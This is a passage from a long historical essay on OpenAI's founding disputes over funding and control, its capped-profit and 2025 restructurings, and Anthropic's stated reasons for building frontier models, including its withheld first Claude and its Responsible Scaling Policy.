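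Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He asked for 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

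Donors could have paid for the first purchase. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to company figures in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). Donors were much less likely to cover costs that multiplied each year into the billions. Even the $10 billion looks low now, since Geo News reported that by May 2026 OpenAI had raised hundreds of billions of dollars to build its computing power.

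One item on Sutskever's list went beyond balancing Google: he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought one chip design would put it on an almost equal footing with Google, and exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras would put it "far ahead of the competition". That is more than a counterweight needs to stop a rival from dominating, and it could let OpenAI dominate instead. Two months later, the founders were arguing about who would control OpenAI if that happened.

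### The fight over control, September 2017

Musk and OpenAI's other leaders agreed quite easily that they needed a company. On 13 July, after meeting Musk, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now, and that he and Sutskever felt the same. A week later, after Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit working on research and hardware from 2018, and at some unknown date a "Government project". On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best Dota players in one-on-one matches. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

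The founders could not agree on who would run the company. At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote up Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. The two would accept Musk having a lot of control at first. Their only condition that seemed fixed was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million, because the data centre alone would cost that much. Musk found the message "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

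Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to Brockman. On 13 September he proposed that he appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman held three seats. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

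On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure under negotiation gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship and that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to.

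Musk's proposal did call for his control to shrink, so the dispute was about whether he would let that happen once AGI was close. He had refused to rely on Page's good intentions or on an ethics board inside Google. Sutskever and Brockman now held him to the same standard, and it is hard to see how he could have met it, since he wanted majority ownership and initial control based on what he said he would do later.

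In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had led them not to press the question of control, while Altman had "stood his ground" on it. This suggests that the need for hardware was not the only thing driving OpenAI's choices.

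Musk answered within ten minutes that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool" paying for their start-up. They dropped the for-profit plan. According to Geo News, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had once demanded 90% of the company and had always sought a majority. The 90% figure does not appear in the published emails.

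### "Certain failure relative to Google"

OpenAI was still short of money after returning to the nonprofit. In late September Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. He mentioned one donor who disliked the for-profit plan and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. OpenAI's safety staff were worried about it, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the lab's credibility.

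On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who by then worked on AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The count was weak evidence for such a strong claim. Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

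Late that night Karpathy sent Musk a longer analysis. He thought compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. Anyone could copy a published algorithm almost at once, but only a lab with huge resources could get the most out of it. He argued that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale, and warned that if it kept publishing without being able to compete, it "might in fact be making things worse" by giving Google its advances for free.

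This came close to the question the founders had skipped in 2015, whether a new lab might hasten the outcome they feared. Karpathy responded by looking for more money, though he could have concluded that OpenAI should publish less, or that it should leave capability research to others and work on safety. He saw drawbacks in turning OpenAI into a for-profit business, since building a product would distract from research and investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which could sell self-driving cars and spend the revenue on AI.

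Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February that "Andrej is exactly right". He said Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small, though not zero. Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there, so both had an interest in that conclusion. By OpenAI's account, Musk offered a budget of $1 billion immediately, rising exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. Geo News reported that Altman later testified he had balked because Tesla "needs to serve its customers and sell cars".

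Brockman had answered Musk's "certain failure" email an hour before Karpathy did. He wanted a major expansion of OpenAI itself, and he called "the moral high ground" the lab's biggest tool. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He used the Cold War slogan "better red than dead" to argue that OpenAI should let a rival win rather than "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

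In the rest of the email, however, Brockman planned custom hardware and a massive data centre, and wanted to increase the staff to 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three years. A lab that believes this will see little reason to let someone else win, because it would expect any other winner to be less safe.

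Musk left the board on 20 February. According to OpenAI, he told the staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue their path to raising billions a year, while he worked on advanced AI at Tesla. That December he wrote that the chance of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" without a dramatic change in execution and resources was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." His prediction applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically, and OpenAI was about to make the change in resources he described. People often overlook this condition and read the prediction as a failed one.

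### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Musk had seen a draft a week earlier and replied "Sounds fine". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had covered only "creative" work, so the published definition set a higher bar. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

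Under the heading of technical leadership, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gave no reason. Governments and rivals may listen more to a lab that builds the strongest systems, and researchers may need such systems to study how they fail. Both claims could be checked, but OpenAI treated the matter as settled. A lab that must stay at the cutting edge also has to speed up whenever its rivals do.

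The second passage is the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI worried that labs nearing AGI might find themselves in "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that got close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

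This was a serious answer to the charge that the founders simply wanted to win, and an unusual thing for a company with rivals to promise. If two careful labs are neck and neck near the end, one of them can drop out, and the other gains time for safety work. Several features limit how often that could happen:

- OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The founding argument starts from the belief that the likely builder is worse, so a lab that accepts the argument will tend to find its rivals wanting.
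- The trigger is a forecast, and forecasts of AGI differ widely. OpenAI would also have to know how far a rival had got, while expecting, as it wrote in the same document, that labs like itself would publish less for safety and security reasons.
- The clause covers only the end of the race. It places no limit on how fast OpenAI goes before then, or on a race against a lab it distrusts, which is the one the founders had feared.

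### Capped profits and Microsoft

While it was writing the Charter, OpenAI was also designing a way to take investment. In March 2018 Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest for a return of at most 50 times their money. Zilis reported that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons". A year later OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which capped returns at 100 times for its first investors, led by Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

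Altman wrote in his draft of the announcement that OpenAI had to scale much faster than planned, expected to need many billions of dollars, and had not managed to raise that much as a nonprofit. Becoming an ordinary for-profit, he reasoned, might have meant giving up the mission. In the hybrid, the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first. Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

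The draft also reworded the stop-and-assist promise, describing OpenAI as "willing to merge" with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. A merger is a weaker commitment than stopping, because it leaves OpenAI's people with a share in the result and requires the other organisation to agree.

OpenAI had dealt with Microsoft before. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included OpenAI promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. In December 2018, when OpenAI was still running at least partly on Google's machines, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move its computing "from Google to Microsoft".

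Microsoft made a larger deal with OpenAI in July 2019, investing $1 billion. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It said the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. By then OpenAI was also selling a very successful product, ChatGPT, which it had released in November 2022 and started charging for shortly afterwards.

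### What the 2025 restructuring left

Later investors put pressure on the limits OpenAI had adopted in 2019. Late in 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more ordinary for-profit company without profit caps, Business Standard reported. In December OpenAI proposed making the business a public benefit corporation, which must weigh interests beyond its shareholders', while the nonprofit would run separate charitable projects in health, education and science. OpenAI changed the plan after critics objected and it held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May, OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and that the changes continued a decade of "evolution in furtherance of its mission".

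The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, with 20 conditions that the attorneys general had obtained. The table follows the comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan.

| Commitment | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on investors' returns | A cap, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap; the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and may receive more |
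| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit managed the company | The nonprofit appoints the directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |
| Stop-and-assist | In the Charter | The company had to adopt the Charter as its principles |

Campaigners called this a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable purpose. They also pointed out that the nonprofit, which can halt a release, has an incentive to favor speed, because it gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

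Some evidence suggests that the safety committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for model delays twice, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reported. But the boards of the nonprofit and the company are nearly identical. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement, found that two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. One of them was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding him. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The wording is weaker evidence than the attorneys general's conditions, which can be enforced.

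In June 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had left the clause out of the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. The company would risk a dispute with the attorneys general if it abandoned the Charter, but nobody has tested whether they could make it stop competing.

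In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work and did not mention the clause. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Working with a rival for a time is much less than no longer competing with it and helping it instead. Desmarais (*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion is too strong while the Charter remains in force, but Altman did not explain the omission, although he promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its policy work as guided by the five principles.

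Neither Altman's principles nor the campaigners' discussion of the clause mentions anyone asking OpenAI to invoke it, and neither gives OpenAI's view of whether a rival such as Anthropic would qualify. The question could soon matter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he still believes that in January 2027, he thinks someone has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Whether the clause applies would then depend on whether that developer is ahead of OpenAI and whether OpenAI trusts it.

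Brockman returned to his old position in November 2026. He and Altman wrote in an essay that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They wanted every frontier lab to make the same commitment, whereas OpenAI had made its 2018 promise alone.

### Did the argument lead to commerce?

Altman explained OpenAI's change of structure most plainly in October 2022, after Musk had called its $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch". He said OpenAI had seen "no alternative to a structure change", given the capital it needed and its wish to "give the AGI to humanity". The evidence from 2017 to 2019 supports his claim about capital. Donors had given roughly $135 million, the most optimistic founders expected donations in the hundreds of millions, and the lab thought it needed billions. Musk agreed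 that it needed billions and wanted to raise them through a company of his own.

OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to match Google. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that the lab had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". It could have continued as a well-funded research group that worked on safety and advised governments, which might have satisfied the part of the Charter about helping others. OpenAI ruled that out in a single sentence on technical leadership. Once it had set out to be a counterweight, how much it needed to spend depended on how much Google spent. Karpathy judged OpenAI's prospects against Alphabet's yearly profit of around $20 billion, and the founding argument included no estimate of how much would be enough.

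Critics are right that the argument for matching Google's scale pushed OpenAI towards investors, but it did not determine the terms. The founders considered a cryptocurrency sale, a merger with Tesla and a government project before choosing a structure with real restraints. As Sutskever and Brockman admitted, the founders' own interests in money and control also shaped the choice.

OpenAI's explanation fits 2019 much better than 2024. The founders created the capped company because they needed capital and wanted to protect the mission while they raised it. Five years later OpenAI needed more capital, the new investors objected to the caps, and it proposed a structure without caps that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general won back part of that control. In January 2018 Karpathy had listed pressure from investors among the reasons not to turn OpenAI into a business,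 and Musk had forwarded his analysis to Sutskever and Brockman, telling them Karpathy was exactly right.

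## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier (2020–2024)

By 2020 several senior people at OpenAI no longer trusted the lab, which Altman and Musk had started as a counterweight to Google. Dario Amodei, its vice president for research, resigned late that year with six colleagues, and they founded Anthropic together in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them, as Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), a TIME profile. When Altman argued for starting OpenAI in 2015, he could point to Google as the one company that seemed about to win. By 2021 OpenAI was a serious competitor to Google, so Anthropic's founders had to explain why another was needed.

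At OpenAI, Amodei helped discover the scaling laws, which show that AI models improve predictably as they grow larger and train on more data. His team then led the work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Critics charge that Anthropic's founders sped up the race through this work before they warned about it. The scaling laws also shaped Amodei's fears. He told Perrigo that AI was powerful, potentially dangerous and made from simple components, so "anyone can build it if they have enough money". Sutskever believed in 2016 that progress depended on rare ideas, in which case a few researchers could slow it by keeping their ideas to themselves. But if progress depends mainly on money, someone else can replace any researcher who abstains.

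### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei and his colleagues are usually said to have left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives this as part of the reason in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Perrigo adds that Amodei worried about what scaling combined with market incentives would do to safety, and that he and others discussed leaving in 2020, after OpenAI signed its deal with Microsoft. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model.

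Amodei has talked more about people than about any particular safety dispute. He told Perrigo that "it all comes down to trust", referring to trust among Anthropic's co-founders, and declined to say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. One person who spoke with him in 2020 said that he distrusted both Altman and Brockman. By June 2026 Amodei was blunter, saying in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Business Today that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He said it was better for each side to go off and do things its own way.

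Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that To Vima republished in 2026. They agree that safety mattered but describe years of fighting over power and credit. In 2017 OpenAI dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff after Musk demanded a list of what each person had contributed, and Amodei thought the process needlessly cruel. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

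Amodei then fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei also complained that Altman underplayed his role, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. Early in 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela called the executive into the room, she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said so.

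One of the quarrels did concern the governance of AGI. In autumn 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies, and eventually help them and the American government work towards an international regime for advanced AI. According to To Vima, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei regarded selling AGI to Russia and China as tantamount to treason and considered quitting. The adviser's proposal offered an alternative to assuming that nobody could stop AI, but OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have pursued it far.

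When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither condition would have slowed OpenAI's scaling or undone the Microsoft deal. Both are still consistent with a sincere concern for safety, since someone who distrusts the leaders of a dangerous project has good reason to want to bypass them. Others, including Sutskever, had also come to distrust Altman. Amodei's explanation is therefore plausible, though he has competed with Altman ever since and benefits when people believe it.

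The best evidence of what he wanted from a new company is a memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products and eventually AGI, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He put OpenAI among the market companies. His ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market.

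Anthropic's founders tried to build that balance into the company's legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, can elect and dismiss part of the board. When Perrigo wrote in 2024, the trust chose one of the five directors and was due to choose three by that November. He also pointed out that power still lay with a small group that answered to nobody outside the company. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had once proposed should decide what was good for the world.

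### Access: safety research needs the largest models

Distrust of OpenAI's leaders explains why the founders left, but it does not explain why they went on to build large models. They could have joined a university or advised governments. Anthropic has offered three reasons for building them, which people often run together: its researchers need access to large models, a successful lab can influence its rivals, and a careful lab should not leave the frontier to careless ones. The first is the main argument of Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published in March of that year, which calls the need for safety research on frontier systems "a major reason Anthropic exists". It gives four grounds:

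1. Many of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides for a judge.
3. Researchers care most about future models, so they have to learn how safety methods change as models grow.
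4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

These reasons improved on OpenAI's Charter, which had simply declared that the lab must be on the cutting edge, but each is open to argument. The second requires large models, but not necessarily the largest. The third requires models of many sizes, including some near the top of the range. The first and fourth are the strongest grounds for working at the frontier itself, but both concern dangers that would not exist if nobody built the models, so they justify building one only if somebody else would do so anyway.

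Outsiders can evidently learn something about a frontier model without training one. According to TIME, Anthropic gave the British government's AI Safety Institute an early version of Claude 3.5 to test, and was the first company to announce doing so. But outsiders learn less than the people who built the model, who can change its training, examine the network's internals and compare many versions. A rival lab is unlikely to let outsiders do all that, so the access argument gives some support to having a lab of one's own.

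On its own, though, the argument justifies a fairly modest lab, one that trains models close to the best in the world, studies them, publishes what it learns about safety and sells nothing. But training these models is expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that training Claude 3 had cost somewhere between $30 million and $300 million, that frontier models of 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. Anthropic later wrote in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how its AI model Claude should behave, that commercial success allows it to do research on frontier models. The same need for money had led OpenAI, which began as a donor-funded nonprofit, to turn to investors, and Anthropic's founders had watched it happen.

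In the 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it had to make every effort to prevent this, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act but did not explain how anyone could tell if it had lost that balance.

### Influence: the race to the top

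The argument from influence concerns how other companies behave. Amodei described the situation to Perrigo as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the AI industry's version, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. Amodei said he wanted to change the situation so that "everyone's incentivized to do the right thing". Anthropic calls this a race to the top, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting such a race among the company's values.

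Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, explained how this is supposed to work in an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is not neutral. A frontier company, he said, can develop measures that reduce risk and make them cheap, so that rivals have little excuse not to adopt them. A reputation for responsibility can also help it recruit, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility and perhaps invent measures of their own. Whatever rivals do, the company can tell the world how its own models behave.

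Karnofsky compared this with campaigns for farm animals. He used to run a philanthropy that paid activists to press food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Once a few companies agreed, others quickly followed, and he estimated that perhaps half or more of the pledges had been kept. He added that the campaigns worked because the measures were cheap for the companies. A race to the top can spread safety tests, security practices and published policies, which burden a lab but do not make it lose. It is much less likely to spread slower AI development, which is the most burdensome measure and the one a race discourages.

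Seeking influence justifies more than seeking access does, because rivals copy companies that matter in the market. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". That requires products, customers and a good reputation, but not obviously the best model, since a company in second or third place can still win customers by being more reliable. Karnofsky thought a lab was much better placed with "the most powerful and/or most popular models", which could include a popular lab whose models are less capable than its rivals'.

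### Substitution: if it is coming regardless

The third argument is the one Altman sent Musk in 2015, but with a different rival. It appears in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which dates from January 2026. Anthropic acknowledged there that it was in a "peculiar position" because it was developing a technology it considered potentially one of the most dangerous in history. It called this a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it wrote, then labs that put safety first should be among the leaders, so as not to leave the lead to "developers less focused on safety". The passage cites the 2023 essay, although that essay's case for frontier models is mainly that researchers need them.

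The argument against ceding the frontier is the broadest of the three and the hardest to limit. It requires a lab to keep up with whoever is fastest, sell whatever pays for that, and overtake its rivals if it can. The other two arguments require less, since a lab slightly behind the leader would still have access and might still have influence. The argument also has no natural end, because any lab that judges its rivals less careful can make it. OpenAI's founders had judged Google that way, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI having concluded that they could no longer trust a lab founded to be the safer builder.

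Anthropic's argument depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, and the company has not been entirely consistent about it. In 2023 it wrote that it might prefer AI progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and not those it hoped for. The same essay said that making AI safe might prove easy, take a great deal of scientific work, or be essentially impossible. In the last case, Anthropic's role would be to prove it and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But if institutions can do that once they have good evidence, then powerful AI is not coming regardless, because someone could persuade them to prevent it. Amodei told Perrigo that he could not credibly sound such an alarm in 2024, because the evidence was not there.

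Karnofsky gave the most detailed defence of the substitution argument by imagining that Anthropic stopped. He told 80,000 Hours that rival labs would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who wanted to win, and would not slow down in sympathy. He also rejected the argument that one should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, because he saw little connection between his own choice and those of competitors. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, since others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, but he thought this was a bad trade.

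Karnofsky was describing the field in 2025, when his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the number of top players at about five. Founding a lab in 2021 was a different decision from closing one in 2025, because in 2021 there were fewer competitors and a new lab could change their behaviour more. Karnofsky's reasoning may justify staying in the race without justifying the decision to enter it.

The substitution argument was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman and offered Amodei his job, or a merger with Anthropic. Amodei refused, and Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that he could not have given up more to show his sincerity. The refusal can also be read less favourably. If the aim was to put safety-focused people at the frontier, running OpenAI would have done so at once, and a merger would have left one fewer lab in the race. But the board was losing its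 fight with its own staff and with Microsoft, so Amodei may have doubted that much of OpenAI would be left to run.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's founders did not use these arguments to justify unlimited speed, at least at first. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Unlike OpenAI, which had promised openness and then retreated from it, Anthropic was secretive about capabilities from the start but published its safety research.

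Anthropic also said that it finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Perrigo places the decision not to release the model in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees. Amodei feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race he had feared began.

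Amodei said in 2024 that he suspected delaying Claude's release had been the right thing to do, "but it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" on a podcast in February 2026. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, but its public statements have been consistent since March 2023, and young companies rarely give up the chance to be first.

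The episode partly supports the substitution argument, because another lab released a comparable product within months. But Anthropic's restraint was limited, since it kept training larger models and restricted only what it put on the market, on the principle that it would follow other labs rather than lead them. This rule prevents a race if all the leading labs adopt it, but if one does not, the others lose money and delay the technology's release by a few months. The delay may have had some value, but no one has shown what Anthropic or anyone else achieved with it.

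### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Many people in the AI safety community took Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as a sign of a general policy, and Amodei encouraged that view. He made the access argument, with the limits it implies, on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. He said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations were building, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

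Some people believed they had heard a firmer promise in private. Moskovitz, the early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to a commenter in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a debate on the online forum LessWrong. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled getting much the same impression from a long talk with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but sell only the second-best, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

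The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 tested Anthropic's position. The company said that the new models set industry benchmarks and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. It also stated its hypothesis that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. This was closer to the influence and substitution arguments than to the access argument. Critics on the forums accused Amodei of having misled an investor.

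It is less clear that Claude 3 advanced the frontier than Anthropic's announcement implied. On all but one test, Anthropic compared it with the first public version of GPT-4, which was a year old. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and a reader who collected the results found that the newer version won wherever both models had a score. On 267 word puzzles compiled by another reader, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Claude 3 Opus 27.3. Opus did seem to lead on a set of graduate-level science questions, and many programmers preferred it. One commenter who had at first denied that Opus pushed the frontier used it for a day and decided that it did, "at least a little".

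Anthropic's defenders answered that the company had never made the promise it was accused of breaking. Employees told one questioner that holding back had been a practical priority a couple of years earlier but never an explicit commitment. One wrote that before he joined, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, not as a pledge to stay behind. He considered the company's real commitments to be those in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which limits scaling according to the state of Anthropic's safeguards. These answers came from individual employees, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, critics were still complaining that the company had not clarified what it had committed to.

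Amodei probably described an intention that his listeners took for a commitment, and they could reasonably have expected to be told if it changed. Another participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* included private assurances from senior staff in a summary of the critics' case, "although nobody has quotes". No one has produced a written promise, and Moskovitz's version has reached the public mostly at second hand. But two people who spoke with Amodei separately understood him in nearly the same way, and his podcast remarks support their understanding.

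Anthropic apparently gave investors a different message. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern thought this was consistent with what he had been told, since a company can keep its best model private and still be too far ahead to catch. Others doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to lead.

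The Responsible Scaling Policy changed the basis of Anthropic's restraint, whatever Amodei had said before it. Anthropic had previously avoided going ahead of its rivals, but the policy left it free to lead if its own safeguards were adequate. Readers could learn this from the policy, but Anthropic did not present it as a change of position. According to TIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by some measures the most powerful AI available to the public when it launched in 2024, and Anthropic expected almost $850 million in revenue that year.

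### Did other labs follow Anthropic's lead?

The same policy is the best evidence for the race to the top. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by how dangerous they might be and tied each level to precautions. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Perrigo writes that Amodei hoped this would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

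OpenAI and Google DeepMind did make similar commitments. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies set out to test models for dangerous abilities, define thresholds and attach safeguards to them. TIME said of Anthropic that OpenAI and DeepMind had "followed its lead", which is consistent with the timing and similarity of the policies.

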